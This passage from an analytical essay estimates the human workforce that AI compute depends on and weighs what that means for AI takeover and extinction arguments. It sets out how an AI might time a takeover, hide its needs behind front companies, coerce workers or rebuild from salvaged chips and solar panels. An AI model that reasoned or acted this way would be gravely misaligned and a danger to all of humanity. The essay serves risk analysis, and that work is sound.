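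Lee still said no, because people in one place can't do jobs scattered across the world. Someone has to work in the mine, cut the timber, climb the telephone pole to replace a cable, and crawl under the building to connect it. A robot might do 99% of each job, but a person has to be there for the other 1%.

We can turn this into arithmetic. If *S* sites each need somebody present at every hour, and each round-the-clock post takes five people, the workforce *W* must satisfy

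$$W \geq 5S$$

however much of the work is automated. A thousand sites need at least 5,000 people, and 100,000 sites need 500,000. Cotra's thousand people could staff only 200.

A round-the-clock post takes five people, which limits automation most at small sites. At a mine with 500 workers, 1% of the work is five full-time jobs, exactly enough to fill one post. At a workshop with 50 workers, 1% is half a job, but the post still takes five people, so automation can remove at most 90% of the jobs even if robots do 99% of the work.

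Many sites don't need anyone at night, however, and some need only occasional visits. Filling one weekday position takes 2,080 hours a year, which requires about 1.2 people after allowing for holidays and illness. A weekly visit with two hours of work and six of travel takes 416 hours a year, so one worker can look after about four sites.

| Staffing at each site | 1,000 sites | 100,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
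| One person at every hour | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| One person on weekdays | 1,200 | 118,000 |
| A weekly visit | 240 | 24,000 |

Some of Lee's own examples suit traveling crews. Telephone poles don't need someone there all the time, and the world's grid workers already look after an average of 17 kilometers of line each. Traveling works badly where faults need fixing quickly. A gas plant stops within hours if the only compressor on its pipeline fails, whereas a chip factory with a month's supply of a chemical can tolerate a few idle days at the chemical plant.

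Lee's figure of tens of millions of people also implies millions of sites. At five people per site, 20 million could staff four million sites around the clock. That many might be right for a civilization that makes everything people use today, which is roughly what Lee had in mind. A stock of AI chips doesn't need fiber cables to people's homes or most of the world's mines and farms, but nobody has counted the sites it does need.

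### Which jobs robots could take

Robots in data centers mostly do simple jobs so far. Google said in 2024 that it was testing large mobile robots to move materials and handle storage media, according to Robotics Tomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026). Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) describes robots that patrol buildings, take sensor readings and drill holes during construction.

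Patrols and inspections are part of the work of guards and engineers, and drilling is part of the builders' work. Of the 6.2 workers per megawatt in the central estimate, all data center staff make up only 0.5 and data center builders 0.2. Server and network manufacturing takes 2.4, so a robot that could plug in cables and assemble racks could reduce the workforce far more than one that patrols corridors.

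Chip factories may offer less room for savings. Lee guesses that they have already automated most routine tasks and that the remaining workers are there to fix machines. He thinks that in other factories it will often be cheaper to use a simple robot that does 90% of a job and have a person bring it boxes of parts. He expects humanoid robots to be the best sign of whether machines can take over the rest.

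Cotra said companies were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though the robots weren't very useful at the time. She thinks this is mainly because their software isn't good enough. Lee emphasizes their bodies more, especially the hands, which have far fewer touch sensors than human hands. But he said cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do a lot if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

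If the robots were good enough, making enough of them might not take long. With AI as the only customer for chips, 30 GW would need about 203,000 workers, who work some 357 million hours a year. About 71,000 robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, could replace them. If companies made 10,000 robots this year, the rate Cotra used as an example, and doubled production every year, they would make a total of 70,000 within three years and a million within seven.

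Keeping the robots working could be harder. Lee imagined a robot that returns to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. If each repair takes a person four hours, a million such robots need 118,000 repairers. If each robot breaks down only once a year, the number falls to about 2,300. Cotra's thousand people could spend only 1.76 hours a year on each of a million robots, even if they did nothing else. Her scenario therefore works only if the robots rarely break or do nearly all their own repairs.

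A robot's reliability also affects how many technicians a campus needs. A 1 GW campus has about 99 hardware faults a day. A robot that fixed 95% of them would leave about five a day for people to fix. That is enough work for two technicians, but the campus would still need five technicians if someone had to be available at night.

Lee's doubts come partly from watching delivery robots. Six years earlier, he had seen Starship's small sidewalk robots deliver lunches at a university, and they worked well enough that he expected them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that repairs and thin profits are among the reasons. He gives less than a 10% chance that AI will be able to do without people within 20 years, while Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that AI will be able to within ten.

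Cotra expects a period when it's unclear how close AI is to that point, with people doing odd tasks here and there among many robots. The number of people still working would then be a poor guide to how many were needed, because some might be easy to replace and others impossible.

### Knowledge that isn't in the manual

A thousand unskilled workers would also depend on the AI being able to give them the right instructions. Much of what skilled workers know is tacit knowledge, which they learned on the job and nobody has written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left all the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason was that thousands of people in Taiwan each know something like which settings stop a particular machine from malfunctioning.

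Cotra gave two reasons why AI might cope. Companies could train AI systems on those tasks before the experts were gone, because automating the tasks would be profitable. Or AIs might become good enough at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure the financial incentive to replace factory workers was that strong, since replacing them would save their salaries but might not make the factory much faster. Cotra answered that TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet demand. Collier, the interviewer, had pointed out that American chip factories struggle to find trained people. Lee accepted that building more factories would be profitable. But if the obstacle is expertise that Taiwanese engineers can't easily pass on to Americans, it may be just as hard to pass on to an AI. Collier also noted that there is less reason to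 train AI on obscure jobs further up the supply chain, though Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn those.

The lockouts provide limited evidence. Con Edison's managers kept the power on, but 1,000 of them had once done the work themselves. BP spent a year training its replacements while the experienced workers were still there. Neither company lost everyone who understood its equipment, so neither case tests Lee's hypothetical.

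National Grid's accident suggests that trial and error will be more useful in some jobs than others. An AI could learn much about the right settings for a chipmaking machine by experiment, because it can ruin a batch of chips and try again as long as it has spare materials and doesn't break the machine. Too much pressure in a live gas network can blow up a house, so for that job an AI would do better to rely on records, simulations or someone who had done it before.

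### Training and spare people

A small workforce that has to last also needs trainees. If people spend one year learning a job and stay in it for ten, there must be one trainee for every ten workers, or two if they stay for only five. Half of data center operators told Uptime in 2020 that they struggled to fill jobs, and Uptime expected a wave of retirements in the United States and Western Europe. Ascierto and colleagues found that very few data center jobs strictly require a degree, since experience is usually enough, so an AI that was good at teaching might shorten the training.

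Automation also creates some jobs. Ascierto and colleagues forecast that data centers would need more than 165,000 people in controls and monitoring by 2025, partly because operators wanted to automate more and run more equipment remotely.

Small crews are also less able to cover absences. Before the pandemic, some power plants planned to house their staff on site once they had lost 40% of their control-room operators or 20% of their instrument technicians, according to EPRI. A post with five people reaches the 40% mark when two fall ill, and an isolated site with a single post can't borrow someone from another crew as a large plant can.

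Most of the earlier coefficients come from real companies, whose headcounts already include trainees and staff who cover absences. These people therefore need to be added only to totals built up from the minimum number of posts, not to the 96,000 or the 186,000.

### Revised low totals

For a few weeks, the operating workforce for 30 GW could fall well below the earlier low estimate of 24,000. If operators could get by with 60% of the usual hours, as Con Edison seems to have done, they would need 14,400 FTEs, or 8,000 people working 72 hours a week. Those people would make no replacement hardware, and deferred maintenance would build up. This estimate may count some savings twice, because the 24,000 already excludes new drilling and customer service.

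A lasting cut of that size needs much more automation. The estimates below start from the 203,000 people needed for 30 GW if AI is the only customer for chips. They assume 1,000 operating sites, such as data centers, gas plants, compressor stations and substations, each with one round-the-clock post. They also assume 5,000 factories and other suppliers, each with one weekday job. The 5,000 comes from the number of suppliers to the lithography company ASML, and the true number could be much higher.

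The estimates allow for 70,000 robots that last five years. Each robot takes a tenth of a person-year to make and needs a four-hour repair every month. The total also includes one trainee for every ten workers. When a site's remaining work needs fewer people than its post requires, the estimates use the number required for the post.

| Workers for 30 GW | Operation | Replacement | Making and repairing robots | Trainees | Total |
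|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% automated, a post at every site | 5,000 | 15,800 | 3,300 | 2,400 | 26,500 |
| 99% automated, a post at every site | 5,000 | 5,900 | 3,300 | 1,400 | 15,600 |
| 99% automated, weekly visits instead of posts | 450 | 1,600 | 3,300 | 500 | 5,900 |
| The same, with robot work also 99% automated | 450 | 1,600 | 30 | 200 | 2,300 |

Going from 90% to 99% automation removes nine-tenths of the remaining work but only about 40% of the remaining workers, because most sites are already down to a single post. Letting crews travel between sites then reduces the workforce by almost as many people again. Most of the workers still needed after that make and repair robots.

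Getting down to a thousand people takes still more automation and less frequent visits. Weekly visits to 6,000 sites occupy about 1,400 people, even if they have almost nothing to do there. With a visit every two weeks and 99.6% of all the work automated, including work on the robots, the total is about 900. So Cotra's figure of a thousand isn't impossible for a compute base as large as the world's at the end of 2025, but it requires robots far better than today's and a supply chain in which problems that need a person can wait two weeks.

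The workforce shrinks more slowly than the compute base. With 99% automation and a post at every site, 1 GW would need about 7,700 people, half as many as 30 GW, because it would still need one person at each of the 5,000 suppliers. If the chips didn't have to be replaced, 1 GW would need only 165 people to staff one post at each of its 33 operating sites (five per post), plus a few trainees and robot repairers.

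All these totals depend heavily on the number of sites. They exclude the suppliers' own suppliers and anyone who provides the workers' food or medical care. If the full chain had 100,000 sites instead of 6,000, weekly visits alone would take 24,000 people, and filling one weekday job at each site would take 118,000.

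## What the totals imply for the claim that an AI could discard humanity

AI safety researchers disagree about how much it protects us that AI depends on people for power and repairs. An AI might need nobody once it had enough robots, and even before then it would need only some of us. If keeping AI running takes a million workers, the AI has a reason to keep those workers alive, but no obvious reason to do the same for the other eight billion people.

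### Killing everyone

AI Impacts argues that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI that relies on human-run power grids and chip factories. It was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that AI will cause human extinction. He wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that if everyone dropped dead in a society like today's, the AI would lose too.

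AI Impacts accepts that an AI might work out how to run the grid and the factories by itself, but thinks it couldn't be confident without trying, because people learn many of the skills on the job. Robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't be enough, since most people have such hands and still can't run a chip factory. The AI would have to practice, and AI Impacts thinks people would notice it making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

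The AI may not have to hide its practice, which weakens this last point. A chip factory's owner would welcome an AI that ran the factory and produced more chips. Cotra expects companies to race to automate this work, and if they do, they would give the AI its practice and pay for it.

But an AI wouldn't learn from practicing alongside people whether it could manage without them. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could keep an industry going alone, however badly. She notes that nobody would hand AI research over to barely adequate AIs, so it would be hard to tell when they had reached that point. The same is presumably true of power plants, and an AI would have as much trouble telling as we would.

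Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, and his team considered this dependence on people when they studied whether an AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that the AI would have to aim at extinction, control key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support. The team concluded that an AI missing any one of these would fail, but it couldn't rule out an AI that had all four.

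An AI that killed most people would still have to act against the survivors while society collapsed, so it would need to be able to operate without human help. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team's report as saying that by then the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Vermeer's condition requires less than AI Impacts' argument does. To outlast the last survivors, an AI needs only the work of the operating workforce, which is about 45,000 people for 30 GW and far fewer for a single site. It also needs the work of the 141,000 people who replace its equipment, and of their suppliers, if it is to last indefinitely.

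A commenter on AI Impacts' post agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how many more. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his coauthor Nate Soares argue that an AI could use our infrastructure until it had built its own. It could run on our computers, take control of our machines, and use existing robots to build better robot factories. They also point out that a company can copy a trained model onto as many computers as it has, and estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running in August 2025.

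An AI can increase its thinking capacity by copying itself, but this doesn't add physical labor. If the copies need more chips, each extra megawatt of computing takes about six more people to run and replace. Yudkowsky and Soares don't contradict AI Impacts on the main point, though, because an AI that uses human infrastructure until it has its own must keep the workers alive until then. But they reject the idea that this dependence would last.

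We can work out roughly when an AI would prefer to wait. Let *p* be its chance of surviving if it killed everyone today, and *q* the chance that people or a rival AI would stop it before it became self-sufficient. If it cares only about surviving, killing everyone today is the better bet when

$$p > 1-q$$

An AI with a 10% chance of managing alone should therefore wait, unless it thinks the chance of being stopped first is above 90%. A model that expected its developer to replace it within months might put the chance that high. A large workforce makes *p* small but has no direct effect on *q*.

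This argument assumes that the AI plans ahead. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI without long-term goals might not care whether it survived, though it would also have less reason to seize power. Some people kill others and then themselves, and an AI could do the same. John Clark Levin considers this kind of irrationality a serious possibility. In a 2026 forum post, he writes that when today's AIs defy people, it is usually because they have lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. The need for human workers would not deter an AI in that state.

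### Rebuilding from salvage

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI might survive even if all human labor stopped at once. He imagines that all humans are dead and that an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann is running on one chip attached to a solar panel, with two robots it operates remotely. Whenever the robots find another chip and solar panel, they can start another copy of the AI. They can also build more robots from scrap.

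Byrnes points out that solar panels last about 30 years and that houses as well as data centers contain graphics chips. The AI couldn't make new chips, so it would take care to keep the ones it had cool and free of dust. Eventually it would need a chip industry, but he thinks a minimal one could be much simpler than ours. For example, machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons are far easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines. They are also very slow, but an AI with plenty of time might fill a square kilometer with them, which no company would do.

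The power supply for this is modest. Today's strongest models need several chips, so a more realistic starting point is a server with eight, which draws about 14 kilowatts. At six watts of panels for each watt of steady power, as in the earlier solar example, the server needs 84 kilowatts of panels, or about 210 panels of 400 watts each. It also needs 280 kilowatt-hours of storage, roughly the capacity of four electric car batteries. A human crew could install all of this in a few weeks.

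Two robots are a bigger problem, because each depends on the other for repairs. Suppose each robot breaks down once a week on average, as in Lee's example of the worn-out elbow motor, and the other takes four hours to fix it. If the second robot breaks during a repair, the AI has no working robots, which happens after about five months on average. A third robot extends the average to about six years, if one robot at a time does the repairs. If two robots each broke down only once a year, it would take about a thousand years for both to be broken at once. The plan therefore depends on how reliable the robots are and how many survive at the start.

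(This assumes that the robots can fix every fault with the parts they find. Robots built from scrap might also be less precise than the ones that built them, and each generation could be worse than the last.)

A critic in the same discussion replied that the grid would collapse within days and power plants would break down within weeks or months, so the AI would have no electricity for its building projects. Byrnes answered that he had included solar panels so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. The critic, who had missed this, then agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, although slowly and painfully.

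Byrnes and the critic still disagreed about how much computing power the first dangerous AI would need, and the critic expected it to need much more. This matters because an AI that needed 10 MW would require about 150,000 panels, and two robots couldn't do all the work of the roughly 30 people who normally staff a data center that size.

No one in these debates gives a number of workers. The table matches their assumptions with either the central totals or the range that includes suppliers.

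| Whose argument | What runs the AI | Who must keep working | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Today's chips, indefinitely | Operating and replacement workforces, and suppliers | 600,000 to 1.1 million |
| Vermeer's team | Today's infrastructure, until nobody is left | Operating workforce | 45,000 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Human infrastructure, then the AI's own | Everyone at first, then nobody | Falls to zero |
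| Byrnes | A few chips on solar power | Nobody | 0 |
| Byrnes's critic | Many chips on the grid | Operating workforce, especially for electricity | 1,500 per GW |

The first and fourth rows can both be right, because killing everyone could end nearly all of today's AI computing and still leave one server running on a roof. That would be a terrible result for an AI that wants to keep what it has, but it might be good enough for one that only wants to survive and can wait centuries.

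### Keeping only the workers

Even if an AI needed people, it might not need most of them. The table shows each workforce as a share of the world's population of 8.3 billion. The last two columns also include the people needed to maintain the workers' present living standards, and everyone's families, using the earlier estimate of about nine residents per worker.

| Workers needed | Share of humanity | With support workers and families | Share of humanity |
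|---|---|---|---|
| 186,000 | 0.002% | 1.7 million | 0.02% |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 9 million | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 92 million | 1.1% |
| 50 million | 0.6% | 460 million | 5.5% |

Even if AI needs 50 million workers, more than 99% of people are not among them. The last two columns of the bottom row probably overstate how many people would be protected, because a guess as high as 50 million may already include the people who feed and house the other workers. Workers and their families would by themselves make up half of humanity only if AI needed about 1.8 billion workers, or 90 for every AI chip sold through 2025.

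One counterargument is that workers can't do their jobs without markets and working states. A chip engineer in Taiwan relies on roads, police, banks, a currency, doctors and farmers. If an AI depended on whole countries functioning, the protected group would be much larger. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States together have about 560 million people, or 7% of the world's population. Adding China brings the share to about a quarter.

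An AI probably would not need whole countries, however. Chip factories need markets mainly because customers fund them, and an AI that could direct the work itself might accept factories that lost money. States provide order and settle disputes, but they can do this for a small part of the population. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, notes that where most wealth comes from minerals, the rulers need very few of their citizens. Some governments have kept oil flowing while much of the country was poor or at war. An AI's need for markets and states therefore seems to protect more people than those on the payroll, but perhaps not most people.

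Workers' concern for other people may protect those people too, because a line worker whose parents and friends were in danger might well stop coming to work. If each of a million workers had 100 people they cared about that much, the protected group could be as large as 100 million, or 1.2% of humanity. For ten million workers, it could be as large as a billion. The real numbers would be lower, because workers know each other and have friends in common.

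A small workforce also protects much better against an indiscriminate disaster than against a selective one. Suppose a round-the-clock post has five trained people, and deaths occur at random.

| Share of people who die | Posts with at least one of the five left |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 99% | 5% |

One survivor isn't enough to fill a post. An AI that depended on its present staff therefore couldn't risk a random disaster that killed 90% of people, even though they make up only a few thousandths of a percent of humanity. It would have to shelter the right people first, which would be hard to do without anyone noticing.

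This protection disappears if the AI can train unskilled people to do the work. After a disaster that killed 99% of people, 83 million would still be alive, more than 400 times the 186,000 direct workers. An AI that could direct unskilled people through cameras and earpieces could fill its posts with any survivors willing or forced to work. This is one reason Cotra's question about unskilled workers matters. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, suggested in an interview with Rodriguez that superintelligent AIs might coach unskilled people through construction tasks by phone, as a step toward an economy run by robots.

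### Coercion and refusal

Necessary workers can bargain, at least in principle, because they can stop working. In conversation with Lee, Cotra said that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors becomes very relevant to takeover. AI Impacts notes that skilled workers are spread around the world, and that winning over all of them would be much harder than winning over a small group the AI could choose.

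If one person in 10,000 would willingly work for an AI that had turned against humanity, there would be 830,000 such people in the world, more than four times the direct workforce for 30 GW. But only about eight of them would be among TSMC's 84,000 employees. The AI can therefore rely on volunteers once it can use anyone, but as long as it needs people with particular skills, it has to persuade nearly all the people it already depends on.

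Coercion also takes labor. Guarding each of the 6,000 sites in the earlier automation example around the clock would require 30,000 guards, who could also refuse. An AI watching through cameras and phones might need fewer guards. Lee said he hoped people wouldn't put up with a society in which an AI told them what to do through an earpiece, but he didn't argue that they could prevent it.

A strike's power depends on which workers stop. The 22,200 fuel workers in the central estimate could shut down gas-fired sites within hours if pipelines stopped with them. The 33,000 people who make chips, memory, packaging and the machines that produce them have much less immediate power, because existing chips would keep working for years. Data center technicians fall in between. If they stopped repairing servers, the number of working servers would shrink gradually, but a failed cooling pump could stop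 part of a building the same day.

If only 1% of workers refused to work, their colleagues could cover for them. An AI could also rely on managers, contractors and anyone it had trained in advance, much as Con Edison did during its lockout. To stop the AI, workers would have to act together in large numbers or hold jobs that nobody else could do.

To stop a hostile AI by refusing to work, the workers would also have to know they were working for it. Only 15,000 of the 186,000 direct workers, or 8%, are data center staff. A gas worker in Texas supplies a pipeline that also serves homes, and TSMC's engineers make chips for phones as well as AI. Most of these workers couldn't tell whether their output was keeping a hostile AI running. Even if they suspected it was, they would hesitate to stop work, because hospitals and households would lose power along with the data center.

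A workforce of millions has a great deal of bargaining power only if its members know there is something to bargain about. The workers and their employer might not know they were supplying an AI. It could order gas through a company with a human director and pay its bills on time. The workers would get their wages as usual, and nobody would have to persuade them to betray anyone. In Cotra's view, an AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needed, perhaps in secret.

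A large workforce still makes secrecy harder. If an AI needed unusual work from a million people, some of them would talk, and reporters and governments would start asking questions. But the AI could keep ordinary work going without arousing much suspicion. The workers' best chance to refuse may therefore come when the AI asks for something new, such as a factory for robots that can run the power plants.

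### Takeover while people still do the work

AIs could rule people while still needing them as workers. In his Cold Takes blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain us all. Cotra also thinks it plausible that AIs could take over and keep firm control while people still did important physical jobs. She therefore argues that we shouldn't wait for a self-sufficient AI before introducing measures to control AI systems.

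Conquered people have often lost most of their power even though their rulers needed them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares a superintelligent AI to the Normans, who conquered England and reorganized its land, law and church so that power ran through their own networks. The Normans were a small minority and needed English peasants to work the land. The essay also describes European states extracting labor and resources from Africa for their own industries. The comparison is imperfect because the conquerors had soldiers in the places they ruled, while an AI would need robots or loyal humans to do the same work.

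Conquest doesn't always require many deaths. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. An AI that still depended on workers would have good reason not to kill them if a threat or a bribe could get them to cooperate.

Present systems don't seem able to take over even in this weaker sense. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that this year's International AI Safety Report found them incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Axios also reports recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. To cause a loss of control, AI systems would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. None of these abilities requires an AI to make its own chips, so a takeover could come well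 before self-sufficiency.

The workers' position would get worse as the AI built robots, because each robot that could do a necessary job would mean the AI needed one fewer person. An individual worker might accept good wages to build the robots, especially if the first ones replaced people in other industries. By the time robots threatened everyone's job, a strike might achieve little. The workers would do better to strike early, while the AI still needed them, but they would probably find it hardest to agree on a strike before anything had gone wrong.

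AI's dependence on human workers could end at one of Cotra's later milestones, which Planned Obsolescence calls "supremacy". An industry reaches it when it would produce more if people left it altogether. Chess is already at this point, because a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program. If the whole chain that produces and powers AI got there, human workers wouldn't be worth the cost of their food. Cotra thinks AIs could easily take over by then if they wanted to.

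Yudkowsky and Soares expect any protection people get from being useful to run out in the same way. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, also on their book's website, argues that happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and that even an AI that wanted a variety of opinions could design a range of other AIs to provide it. This argument applies to superintelligent AI with good machines. The number of workers matters while an AI is brilliant at planning but has clumsy robots, and the argument doesn't establish how long people would stay useful to such an AI.

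Whether people would survive after that depends on what the AI wanted, and Greenblatt thinks many might. He sees three main ways a takeover could kill people. The AI might kill them to make its takeover easier, its industry might expand until the Earth was uninhabitable, or it might actively want them dead. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction.

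His main reason for not going higher is that keeping people alive would take few resources. He estimates that sheltering everyone would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, which would reduce the resources a patient AI could eventually reach in space by less than a billionth. An AI might accept that loss if it cared even slightly about people, or if other powerful beings valued human survival and offered something in exchange. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly predicts that humans will survive but be disempowered, because AIs could keep them alive safely and with trivial resources.

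Critics reply that a billionth of a vast total is still an enormous amount, so an AI with a slight preference for keeping humans might still prefer an extra galaxy, just as someone who slightly likes apples may buy only peaches. Greenblatt answers that he means an AI willing to give up a little for people's survival, however rich it becomes. Workforce estimates can't help determine whether AIs would care in that way, because that depends on their values.

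The number of workers bears mainly on the first of Greenblatt's three causes. He mentions that an AI might spare people to keep human allies during a transitional period, and he thinks killing large numbers before it was secure could provoke a stronger response. The second cause, industrial expansion, accounts for more of his estimate of extinction risk than either of the others. It would become a danger mostly after the AI had its own industry and no longer needed human workers, so its need for 186,000 or even 50 million of them today would not protect people then.

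Levin thinks Greenblatt's estimate is too low. He expects either few deaths or almost total extinction, because people would fight back once they saw that an AI was making the planet uninhabitable. They would defeat it early, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board and few of which kill around half the passengers.

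His overall forecast gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills under 1%. He says an AI takeover would therefore kill about 89% of people in expectation. This follows if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers and half of humanity dies in the second. Expected deaths are then 33% of humanity, which, divided by the 37% chance of takeover, gives 89%.

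But a takeover that left nearly everyone alive and at work would fall into Levin's third group. If such takeovers made up a third of that group, the chance of takeover would rise to 58% and expected deaths given takeover would fall to about 57%, close to Greenblatt's estimate. Much of the gap between 89% and 50% may therefore come from whether we count an AI that rules a living, working population as having taken over.
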